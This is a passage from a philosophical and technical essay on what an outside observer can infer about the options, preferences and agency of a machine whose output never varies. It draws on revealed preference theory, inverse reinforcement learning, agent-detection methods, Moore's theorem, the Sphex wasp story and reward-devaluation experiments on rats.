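We needed the machines' blueprints to reach these verdicts. An observer who can only watch has just a list of inputs and outputs. She can't choose the inputs or remove x from the options to see what happens.

### The chance of a y

Statistics gives her a limit on how often the system emits y. Suppose the record contains n outputs of x and no y. If each output has the same chance p of being y, independently of the others, the chance of getting this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent level, she can reject every value of p that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. The largest value she can't reject satisfies

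(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound on p is about 3/n. After a thousand x's, the bound is 0.3 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent draws under unchanged conditions, and our machines don't meet those assumptions. If a deterministic machine receives input 0 a thousand times, the first output determines the other 999, so the observer has effectively seen one trial. Conditions may also change. If the Flexible chooser has received only 0s and 1s, the bound is 0.3 per cent, but the machine will certainly emit y when it receives a 3.

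The record is more useful if the inputs come at random from 0 to 4, all equally likely. Any of our machines that emits y on at least one input then has at most an 80% chance of emitting x each time. Its chance of emitting fourteen x's in a row is at most 4.4%, so an observer who saw that run could reject the Table machine and the Flexible chooser. She could never tell the other three machines apart this way.

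The bound limits how often a system takes y, but it doesn't show whether y is an option for that system. Even if the observer knew that the chance of y was exactly zero, she couldn't tell. The chance is zero for both the Fixed machine and the Firm chooser while x is available, but on Knowles's account only the Firm chooser has y as an option.

### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this approach was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not adopted so radical a proposal. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts it with older theories, in which preferences come first and explain choices. Revealed preference theory instead starts with the choices and treats a preference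 ordering as a formal representation of them.

The basic inference is that someone who takes x when she could have taken y prefers x to y. To make it, an observer must already know that y was available, which a record of what the person took doesn't show. An economist who studies shopping can often work out which options were available from the prices and the shopper's budget, but someone watching a sealed box has no similar information.

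A constant record also passes the theory's best-known consistency test automatically. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, someone who picks x when y is available should not pick y on another occasion when x is available. A system that has never produced y can't have broken this rule, whether it rejected y or had no means of producing it. Sen argues more generally, in the paper with the last-apple example, that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

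In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) criticised the idea that choices could replace preferences. Choices can *reveal* preferences only if preferences are something other than the choices themselves. People may also follow a rule of conduct that differs from their preferences, so a guest who always leaves the last apple may want it every time.

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) likewise defends the view that preferences are real phenomena, on a par with unobservable things in science such as electrons. The opposing view, behaviourism, holds that preferences only redescribe what people do. A behaviourist could say that the Fixed machine and the Firm chooser have revealed the same preference because their records match, but we still wouldn't know whether either machine had an option y to reject.

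Even if the system always selects something it ranks at least as high as every other available option, it could produce a thousand x's in very different ways. It might have many options and a strong preference, like a Firm chooser that can select any of 26 letters and scores x far above the rest. It might be indifferent and have a fixed habit, like the Flexible chooser when every input is 2 and its rule for ties always picks x. Or it might have only one option, like the Fixed machine.

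In preference logic, x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". Strict preference for x means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x doesn't, while indifference means that both hold. If y was available, selecting x shows at most that x ≽ y, which is true under both strict preference and indifference. An observer could rule out strict preference if the system sometimes selected y, but it always selects x. If x was the only option, selecting it shows only that x ≽ x, which is true of any option.

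### Assuming the wrong options

An observer who doesn't know which options someone had may have to guess. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two packets will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. Freedman, Shah and Dragan use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) to introduce errors about which options someone was choosing from.

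Their robot infers a person's goals by treating her choices as nearly optimal. In the simplest case, the probability of choosing c from the option set C is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here θ is a hypothesis about the person's goals, r(c) is the reward of c under that hypothesis, and β measures how reliably she picks better options. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The robot uses Bayes' theorem to favour the hypotheses that make her actual choice more probable.

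If C contains only x, the numerator and denominator are equal and the probability is 1 under every hypothesis. The robot should therefore learn nothing from a system with one option, however many x's it sees. But suppose the robot wrongly assumes that C is {x, y}, starts with equal odds that x's reward is 1 higher or 1 lower than y's, and sets β to 1. Each x then multiplies the odds that x has the higher reward by about 2.7. After ten x's the odds are about 22,000 to 1, even if the x's come from a Fixed machine that has no rewards.

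Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the assumed set differs from the real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. They simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids that contained lava and a goal, and ran each kind of error 24 times. In the table, *regret* is how much worse the robot did, by the person's true goals, than a robot that knew the real option set. A negative number means the error helped.

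| Class | Error in the assumed option set | Was the best option available? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds unavailable options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

Exchanging the real and assumed sets turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret, so their regrets cancel out on average. The median regret was zero in every class. B3's mean is so high because a few cases had extremely large regrets, the largest being 24.7.

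B3 can be so harmful because the person's choice may be the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. The robot then infers that she wants the opposite of what she wants. This can't happen in B2 if she had at least two options of different value, because the assumed set includes both and she chose the better one.

That protection disappears for a system with one option. An observer who wrongly assumes that Sen's starving person could have eaten makes a B2 error, and not eating is the worst option in the assumed set. He will infer that she prefers hunger and grow more confident of this every day. In the simulations, B2 errors tended to make the robot less confident than it should have been. Here the observer is overconfident, because he should have drawn no conclusion.

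Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few, because it makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice seems risky for a constant system, which may have only one option. The observer can discover that the assumed set is wrong if the system does something outside it, but a system that always emits x will never do so if x is in the set.

### Separating goals from errors

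Even if the observer somehow learns that both letters are available, she still can't work out what the system is aiming at. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover the reward function that would explain a system's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), identify a key difficulty that they call *degeneracy*. Any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The most extreme example is a reward of zero for every outcome, which makes every behaviour equally good.

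A record that contains only x is consistent with any reward function that never ranks y above x. Ng and Russell suggest heuristics for choosing the reward function that gives the observed behaviour the largest advantage over the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, an observer using such a heuristic could assign 1 to x and −1 to y. The observer would then attribute the strongest possible preference to a machine that was indifferent and chose x out of habit.

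Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward function. They offer a solution for problems with *entropy regularisation*, in which a system gets some credit for keeping its choices random and so occasionally takes poorer options. The observer must see the system pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with different weights on the future. Randomness helps because how often the system takes a poorer option indicates how much poorer that option is. A record in which the system always chose the same option doesn't provide these frequencies, and the bound of 3/n gives at best a minimum for how much poorer the other options are.

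These methods assume that the system is good at achieving its goals, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

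They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the rewards and always produce that behaviour. It follows that behaviour alone rules out no goal whatsoever. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple pairs that fit any behaviour, and for a record of x's they would be:

- a planner that emits x whatever the rewards are, with a reward of zero for everything
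- a planner that takes the option with the highest reward, with 1 for x and 0 for y
- a planner that takes the option with the *lowest* reward, with −1 for x and 0 for y

The first pair resembles the Fixed machine and the second resembles the Firm chooser. The third pair describes a system that hates x and always does what it hates. This description predicts every output correctly, although it sounds absurd.

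Preferring the simplest description doesn't settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of a planner and a reward function determines the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs above are only slightly more complex than the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

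The paper argues less formally that a description of a human that we would find reasonable must be much more complex, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For our machines, the simplest description, "It emits x regardless", is correct for the Fixed machine. But an observer with the same record for the Firm chooser would reach the same conclusion and be wrong.

Observing more behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. We infer that List's diner dislikes alcohol because we assume that people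 usually order what they like.

That assumption is reasonable for diners but would mislead us about the Blocked chooser on inputs 3 and 4, where the backup overrules its comparison. Ostwald and colleagues allow for this in their models by including a probability that an action differs from the decision behind it. A system that decides on x and always does x produces the same record as one that decides on y but always does x instead. They also note that any behaviour is optimal under some cost function, and that finding one need not meaningfully explain the behaviour.

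### Agent or device

An observer who can't identify a system's goals might ask the simpler question of whether it has any. The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we take the *intentional stance* when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate whether to describe a system like this or mechanically. A *device* description states what output follows each input, whereas an *agent* description states what the system is trying to achieve. According to the paper, every physical system can be described both ways, and the question is which description makes more sense of its behaviour.

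They combine many device descriptions into a weighted average, or *mixture*, and do the same for agents. The device mixture gives the observed outputs a probability M_d, and the agent mixture gives them a probability M_g. Before seeing any outputs, the observer regards the two kinds of description as equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, her probability afterwards that the system is an agent is

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

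Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving on a grid with four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move based on the previous move and the type of cell in front of the triangle. Each agent tried to reach one of the balloons but made mistakes at an unknown rate.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach at all. It counted as a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and when it turned whenever it met a wall. When it made a hundred random moves, neither description fitted well, but the probability that it was a device was 92%.

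In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Whether it looked like an agent or a device depended on which agents the observer considered. It looked like a device if those agents had to keep the same goal throughout, and like an agent if they could occasionally switch.

The same method can be applied to a long run of x's. Suppose every input is 0. The device mixture averages over all possible chances of y, with equal weight on each, so it gives n x's in a row a probability of

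M_d = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

Suppose each agent's goal is either to emit x or to emit y. An agent whose goal is x produces the record if it makes no mistakes. Averaging over its unknown error rate gives the same integral as before, so the probability of the record is again 1/(n + 1). An agent whose goal is y produces the record if it makes a mistake every time, which also has probability 1/(n + 1). So M_g equals M_d for every n, and the probability that the system is an agent stays at one half.

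The result changes if the inputs vary. Suppose inputs 0, 1 and 2 each occur 333 times and the output is always x. If the devices have a separate, unknown chance of y for each input, as they did for each situation in the grid, then M_d is (1/334)³, or about 1 in 37 million. An agent has one error rate for all inputs, so M_g is 1/1,000. The odds are now about 37,000 to 1 that the system is an agent.

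All five machines emit x on these inputs, so even the Fixed machine would get these odds. The odds are high because the device mixture treats the three inputs as unrelated, so it gives little weight to a device that ignores its input. If we put half the mixture's weight on devices that ignore their input, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. The 999 x's are evidence for an agent once the observer has chosen her mixtures, but nearly all the strength of that evidence comes from her choice.

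The results get worse when inputs 3 and 4 are added. With the original devices and 200 trials on each of the five inputs, the odds that the Fixed machine is an agent exceed 300 million to 1. The Flexible chooser, which does compare its options, is classified as a device because neither "emit x" nor "emit y" fits its record. We could add a goal of emitting x on low inputs and y on high ones, but then the Table machine would look like an agent too.

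Orseau and colleagues also consider weighting each description by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits in some programming language. "Always emit x" and "try to emit x" are both very short. Both predict every further x, so a longer record doesn't change their relative probability. If the device description, "always emit x", is 3 bits shorter, it stays 8 times as probable however long the run. They say the thermostat is on a "knife edge" for a similar reason, since describing its goal takes about as many words as describing its mechanism.

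### Grading autonomy by comparison with people

Engineers might settle for a measure of how much a system can do without a human operator. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes one for observers who don't know a system's design or purpose. The observer writes the system's actions as a string of symbols and compares it with a string of human actions from a stored table. The score is the *edit distance* between the strings, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. A larger distance means a higher level of autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5.

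Pittman presents a theoretical framework but doesn't test it on any system. To use it, an observer needs sensors that capture the system's actions well enough, and a table of human behaviour on the same task, recorded with the same kind of instrument. The algorithm also computes a score only if the observed actions match the set of actions in the table. Taken strictly, this means a system that emits only x gets a score only if people also do only x. For strings of equal length, the distance is then 0 and the system is at level 1, whether it is a Fixed machine or a Firm chooser.

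If we relax that condition, a Fixed machine that emits five x's where people would have emitted five y's has a distance of 5 and reaches the highest level. The measure also requires assuming that acting unlike a person is a sign of acting without a person's involvement. But a stuck machine acts unlike a person, and a machine that someone is operating badly may too.

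## What an observer learns by changing inputs and options

An experimenter can supply an informative input instead of waiting for one, as an observer who can only watch must. Inputs 3 and 4 are enough to distinguish the Flexible chooser and the Table machine, which emit y, from the other three machines.

The observer learns more by changing the menu. Suppose each box has a switch that takes x off the menu by shutting x's outlet and signaling the change to any part that reads the menu. The Firm chooser then compares only the remaining options, so y wins and comes out. The Fixed machine can produce only x, so nothing comes out. Nothing comes out of the Blocked chooser either, because y wins its comparison but the backup turns the y into an x, which can't leave.

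| Machine | Both letters available | x unavailable | y unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | x | nothing | x |
| Table machine | x on 0 to 2, y on 3 and 4 | nothing on 0 to 2, y on 3 and 4 | x on 0 to 2, nothing on 3 and 4 |
| Flexible chooser | x on 0 to 2, y on 3 and 4 | y | x |
| Firm chooser | x | y | x |
| Blocked chooser | x | nothing | x |

The Table machine and the Flexible chooser matched on every input, but they differ when a letter is missing, because the Table machine's list has no second choice. The Firm chooser now also differs from the Fixed machine. Only the Fixed machine and the Blocked chooser still match in every column.

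The switch has to both shut x's outlet and signal the change. If it only shut the outlet, the Firm chooser would keep selecting x and nothing would come out, just as with the Fixed machine. An experimenter who removes an option therefore needs some assurance that the system can detect the removal.

Silence is also harder to interpret than a y. A y shows that the system can emit y in that situation, but silence could mean either that the system can't emit y or that it would rather emit nothing. For example, if the restaurant has only wine left, List's diner may drink nothing even though he could order the wine, because he prefers to go thirsty.

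The removal test shows that the Firm chooser can emit y when x is gone, but the dispute about autonomy is over whether y was an option when x was there. A Firm chooser with an interlock that opens y's outlet only when x's outlet is shut would pass the test, although it could never have emitted y while x was available. The experimenter can check for an interlock by widening the input slot and entering an 8, which is enough for y to win. With both letters available, the ordinary Firm chooser then emits y, and the interlocked machine emits nothing.

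### Noticing an option and passing it over

A much simpler device would give the same results as the Firm chooser in every column of the table. It follows the rule "emit x if x is on the menu, and otherwise emit y". This device never considers y while x is available, whereas the Firm chooser evaluates y every time and rejects it. The removal test doesn't detect this difference, which matters if autonomy depends on where conduct comes from.

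Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers, since someone who buys the same brand every week may have compared it with the others or never looked at them. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) ask when an observer can work out from a person's choices which options he noticed. They assume that he picks his favorite of the options he notices, and they write Γ(S) for the options he notices on menu S.

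Without some restriction on Γ, the observer could learn nothing, because she could explain any choice by supposing that the person noticed only what he took. The restriction they propose is that Γ is an *attention filter*:

if y is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without y)

In other words, removing an option that he hadn't noticed doesn't change what he notices. This is plausible for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, since that page stays the same when an item disappears from the second.

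Suppose a man orders soup from a menu of soup, salad and pasta. On another day the salad has run out, and he orders pasta. If he hadn't noticed the salad on the first day, he would have considered the same options without it and ordered soup again. So he did notice the salad, although he has never ordered it. He must also like soup better than salad, because he chose soup when he had noticed both. Perhaps he likes pasta best but overlooks it on the longer menu.

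This reasoning gives the observer a way to find out what he prefers. Option a is *revealed to be preferred* to option b if he takes a from some menu and would take something else from the same menu without b. Preferences also carry over in a chain, so if a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than c. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the observer can be sure he noticed y on menu S exactly when there is a menu T, which may be S itself, that meets two requirements:

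1. Removing y from T changes his choice.
2. Every option in S but not in T is revealed to be preferred to his choice from S, and every option in T but not in S is revealed to be preferred to his choice from T.

The second requirement lets an observer draw conclusions about S from what happens on T. If an option is better than the one the chooser took, he can't have noticed it. The options that appear on only one menu therefore played no part in his choice, and he must have noticed the same options on both.

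A system that takes x whenever x is available can never meet these requirements for another option y while x remains on the menu. Let S be any menu that contains both, so that its choice from S is x. There are two kinds of menu T to consider:

- If T contains x, the system takes x from T both with and without y, so the first requirement fails.
- If T doesn't contain x, then x is in S but not in T. The second requirement then says that x must be revealed to be preferred to the choice from S, which is x itself. Nothing can be better than itself, so this requirement fails.

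The proof covers every menu the experimenter could try, so more tests of this kind wouldn't help her. She can't tell whether the Firm chooser has considered y or, like the device with the simple rule, has ignored it. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if someone's choices are fully consistent, an observer can't tell whether he weighs every option or notices only the one he takes.

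The man in the restaurant switched from soup to pasta when the salad ran out, which showed that he had noticed the salad. Someone with settled tastes who had noticed every dish would still have ordered the soup. It is therefore easier to show that an erratic chooser has noticed an option than that a steady one has, although the steady chooser may have considered the options just as carefully.

A switch like his is evidence only if the attention-filter assumption is true. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2024) assume instead that options compete for attention, so each gets less as the menu grows. On that assumption, the man may never have noticed the salad, and he may have noticed the pasta because the menu was shorter. Similarly, removing x from a long menu could lead a constant system to notice y for the first time.

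### Black boxes and hidden counters

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) illustrates the experimenter's general position with an engineer who has a sealed box with input and output terminals. He may apply any voltages or shocks he likes to the input, and he has to deduce what he can about the contents from the output. *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) defines a black box as a system about which anyone can know only what is in a finite list of observed inputs and outputs. The observer may form hypotheses about the inside of the box, but can test them only from outside.

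Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, concludes that a description of such a box should be tested for viability rather than truth, so it is good enough if it keeps working. By that standard, "it stamps an x" and "it compares two letters but overrules any y" are equally good descriptions of the Fixed machine, because they predict the same result in every test we have considered. But the second description is false, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether the machine evaluates anything.

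The mathematician Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that no finite experiment is enough to identify an unknown machine. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and the present state and the input together determine what happens next. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart (quoted in Fields, 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*).

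Suppose the experimenter sends a Fixed machine 1,000 inputs, in any order, and gets x every time. A second machine counts its inputs and emits x for the first 1,000, then y from then on. It would have produced the same record, and the next input would have revealed the difference. If she had sent 2,000 inputs, she would have detected this machine but not one that switches after 2,000 inputs. Fields mentions alarm clocks and time bombs as familiar devices of this kind.

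A long enough test would expose any particular counter, so the theorem doesn't mean that some machine could escape every experiment. But an experimenter never knows whether her own test was long enough. A single y proves that a system can emit y, but no number of x's proves that it can't. Fields makes the same point about internal states, since observation can establish a minimum number of them but never a maximum. An experimenter may therefore be able to prove that a constant system has another option, but she can't prove from outside that it has only one. We know that the Fixed machine has only one option because we have its blueprint.

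An observer can learn more if she knows a limit on the number of internal states, perhaps because she knows how much hardware fits in the box. Suppose a deterministic machine has at most n states and she repeatedly sends it input 0. Within n steps it must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. By then it has passed through every state it will ever reach on that input. So if it has emitted n x's in a row during the run of zeros, it will emit x for as long as the zeros continue.

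Our five machines have no memory, so each has only one state. An experimenter who knew this could try each input once and be finished. The machine that counts to 1,000 needs 1,001 states, but that takes very little hardware, since ten two-way switches have 1,024 settings. If she knew that the box contained ten such switches and no other memory, 1,024 zeros would be enough to show what it does with zeros.

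Mixed inputs take much longer to test. A machine could work like a combination lock and emit y only after receiving ten particular numbers in a row. It needs only ten states to track its progress, but there are 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) possible sequences of ten inputs. A limit on the number of states makes the test finite, but it may still be too long to carry out.

### The wasp and the cricket

Nobody knows such a limit for an animal, and people got a famous story about a wasp wrong by concluding too much from a long run of repetitions. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the original observation in 1879. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside.

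While one wasp was inspecting her burrow, Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. He did this about forty times, and each time she inspected the burrow again instead of taking the cricket straight in.

Dean Wooldridge retold the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), and Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett later made it a standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour. In many versions, the wasp would go on inspecting her burrow indefinitely if the experimenter kept repeating the test.

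The philosopher Fred Keijzer reviewed the evidence in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that it doesn't support the claim that the wasp always repeats its inspection when an observer moves its cricket. Fabre had also tried the experiment in another colony, where the wasps stopped inspecting after two or three interruptions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later researchers also found that the repetition was far from universal. Popular accounts of the experiment left these results out.

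Fabre's forty trials are good evidence that this wasp was very persistent, but not that she would have continued for ever. Moore's theorem explains why forty more trials wouldn't have shown that either. The second colony undermines the claim that *Sphex* wasps in general can't do otherwise, though it doesn't prove that this wasp could have skipped the inspection, since wasps may differ.

The experiment also doesn't show why the wasp went back into the burrow. A moved cricket might be a sign that something is wrong nearby, in which case a second inspection would be sensible. Moving the cricket again only repeats the same input. To find out whether she inspects the burrow because of what the inspection achieves, an experimenter would have to change what it achieves or how much that matters to her.

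### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have done something like this with rats, using a method called *outcome devaluation*. It changes how much an animal wants the result of an action, but leaves the action and its surroundings alone. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used it in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981):

1. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. A second kind arrived from time to time whatever they did.
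2. The experimenters gave some of the rats the food they had worked for and then made them ill with lithium chloride, so that they developed an aversion to it. Other rats developed an aversion to the second food instead.
3. All the rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced no food.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Pressing produced no food in the last stage, so the rats could not learn by trial and error that it now led to something nasty. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Illness in general cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

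In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams varied how much training rats received. Some rats earned sucrose pellets for 100 lever presses and others for 500. He then paired the sucrose with illness for half of each group. After 100 presses, the rats with an aversion to sucrose pressed less in a later test than the rats without one. After 500, the aversion made little difference.

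The usual interpretation is that the extra training had turned pressing into a habit, which the sight of the lever could trigger regardless of how much the rat now valued sucrose. Before the devaluation, an observer would have seen rats in both groups pressing a lever, and the difference between the groups appeared only after the value of the sucrose changed.

Dickinson later called this change "behavioural autonomy" in the title of a 1985 paper, meaning that the behaviour had become independent of the current value of its goal. This is almost the opposite of self-government. On the reasons-responsive account, pressing after 100 rewards is more plausibly the rat's own conduct than pressing after overtraining, because the rat with less training presses less when it has a reason to. The overtrained rat could presumably still leave the lever alone, so both rats have another option, and the test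 shows which of them responds to a reason for taking it.

More practice doesn't always produce a habit. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats with only one lever to press became insensitive to devaluation after long training, but rats that had worked two levers for two different foods did not. So predicting a habit requires knowing what else the animal was doing during training, as well as how long it trained.

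The evidence from people is weaker. In an experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009), people practiced pressing buttons for snacks over one day or three days, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had practiced for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had practiced for three days didn't. For years this was the only published demonstration that extra training makes people keep working for a reward that has lost its value.

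In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people's responses more habitual through longer training. Two of the experiments used a task in which people learned to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task in which they had to withhold responses that no longer earned anything, and two were attempts to repeat the snack study.

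These failures could mean that people stay sensitive to their goals for much longer than rats do, or that the test misses habits that people manage to override. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in 2019. After several days of practice, people who had to respond very quickly often made the old response when it was no longer correct, but with a little more time they made the new one. If the second explanation is right, a person who passes the devaluation test may still have a habit that shows up under other conditions.

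### Changing what an action does

Besides changing the worth of a result, as in devaluation, an experimenter can change which results an action has. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a firm is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

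Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability q, and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

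The first term covers the case where it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, and the second covers the case where it slips and the cheese is on the left. In the original set-up, p is 0.75 and q is 0.9.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
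| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

While the conditions in the first row hold, a mouse that knows them and wants cheese goes right every time, so it is a constant system. The experimenter can find out whether it is an agent by moving the cheese or changing the ice and seeing whether it starts to go left. The mouse has to be aware of the change, so the experimenter could, for example, keep the new conditions in place for many trials to let it learn from them.

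The same method can reveal the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and then changes the ice again. A mouse that cares about its position only as a way to get cheese now has no reason to adapt. If it still adapts, it must care about its position for some other reason. The experimenter can therefore separate a goal from the means of reaching it, which a record of past choices would not allow.

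Kenton and colleagues say that their definition avoids two problems with the method of Orseau and colleagues, who compare how well agent and device descriptions fit a system's behaviour. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description is short, so the method can barely distinguish between them. The method also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may classify something accidentally optimal, like the rock, as an agent. We had both problems when we tried to apply it to a long run of x's.

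We can use the definition to separate two versions of the Firm chooser if we give the letters effects. Suppose each x delivers 10 units of fuel to the machine. In the first version, x's score is fixed at 10. In the second, x's score is the average fuel delivered by the last ten x's, which is also 10. In both versions, y's score is 3 plus the input. As long as nothing changes, both versions emit x on every input.

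The experimenter now changes the supply so that each x delivers only 1 unit, and sends input 0 repeatedly. The first version keeps emitting x forever. In the second, each new x lowers the average by 0.9. After seven, x scores 3.7, which is still above y's score of 3. After eight, x scores 2.8, and the machine switches to y. Only the second version is an agent by this definition.

So a system can be an agent in this sense even if it chose x every time it was observed, provided x always had the best results. This suits the view that unvarying behaviour shouldn't count against a system. But Kenton and colleagues are defining agency, which is weaker than autonomy. A machine that keeps a running average can correct itself in a simple way, but nobody would say on that basis alone that its goals are its own.

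The second version also shows that a test can easily miss adaptation. Suppose the experimenter restores x's supply to 10 units after the machine has turned to y. If she keeps sending input 0, the machine never emits another x, so it never detects the change. Someone who saw only this part of the experiment would conclude that the machine doesn't respond to changes in what x does. Kenton and colleagues assume, in proving that their procedure identifies agents correctly, that every agent makes the best choice under every change the experimenter introduces. This machine fails to do so because it learns about x only by emitting x.

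For a similar reason, the second version would fail the devaluation test that the rats passed after 100 presses. If x stopped delivering fuel and the machine kept its old average when no deliveries came in, nothing that happened to the fuel elsewhere could lower x's score, and the machine's choices would look habitual. To anticipate a bad result and pass the test, the machine would have to store what x delivers separately from what that is worth and combine the two when it chooses, which it doesn't need to do to adapt after bad results.

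### Where the adaptation takes place

The first version of the Firm chooser fails the test only if we leave its builder out. If the builder had known that x would deliver 1 unit, he would probably have given x a lower score. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have made it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say that a machine learning policy that no longer changes after training is generally not an agent, but the system that includes the training process is.

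They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to call the Firm chooser autonomous. If the builder is the only part of the system that responds to the purpose of emitting x, the machine's conduct seems to be the builder's policy and not its own.

The result of the test also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out a real decision, the procedure mislabels whatever that decision directly influences as a decision. The builder described earlier adjusts the Firm chooser's score every morning so that the letter he wants will win. If he also monitors the fuel, the machine's output adapts whenever the supply changes. An experimenter who doesn't know about his visits will credit the machine with a decision that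 the builder made. She can learn from the tests that something is adapting, but not whether it is inside the machine, unless she already knows what else to include.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) base their requirement for agency on how a system processes information internally. They divide systems into three classes. Those in the first class react to the present input and have no memory. Those in the second have internal states but process information by a fixed rule. Those in the third change the rule through their own activity, and only these can be agents. The Firm chooser with a fixed score isn't in the third class. The version that tracks its results plausibly is, because each delivery changes how high y has to score to win. Kagan and colleagues present membership in this class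 as necessary but not sufficient for agency, so the version that tracks its results may still not be an agent.

They also argue that behaviour is a poor guide to whether a system meets their condition, because something outside the relevant process may stop that process from having its usual effect. A brain, for example, keeps its capacity for agency even when the body can't carry out what it intends. The same thing happens if we give the Blocked chooser a score for x that tracks x's results. When x delivers only 1 unit, the score falls, and the result of the comparison changes from x to y. The backup turns each y into an x, so the experimenter sees the same unbroken run of x's that she would see from a machine whose score never changed.

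## What the inside of a system can show

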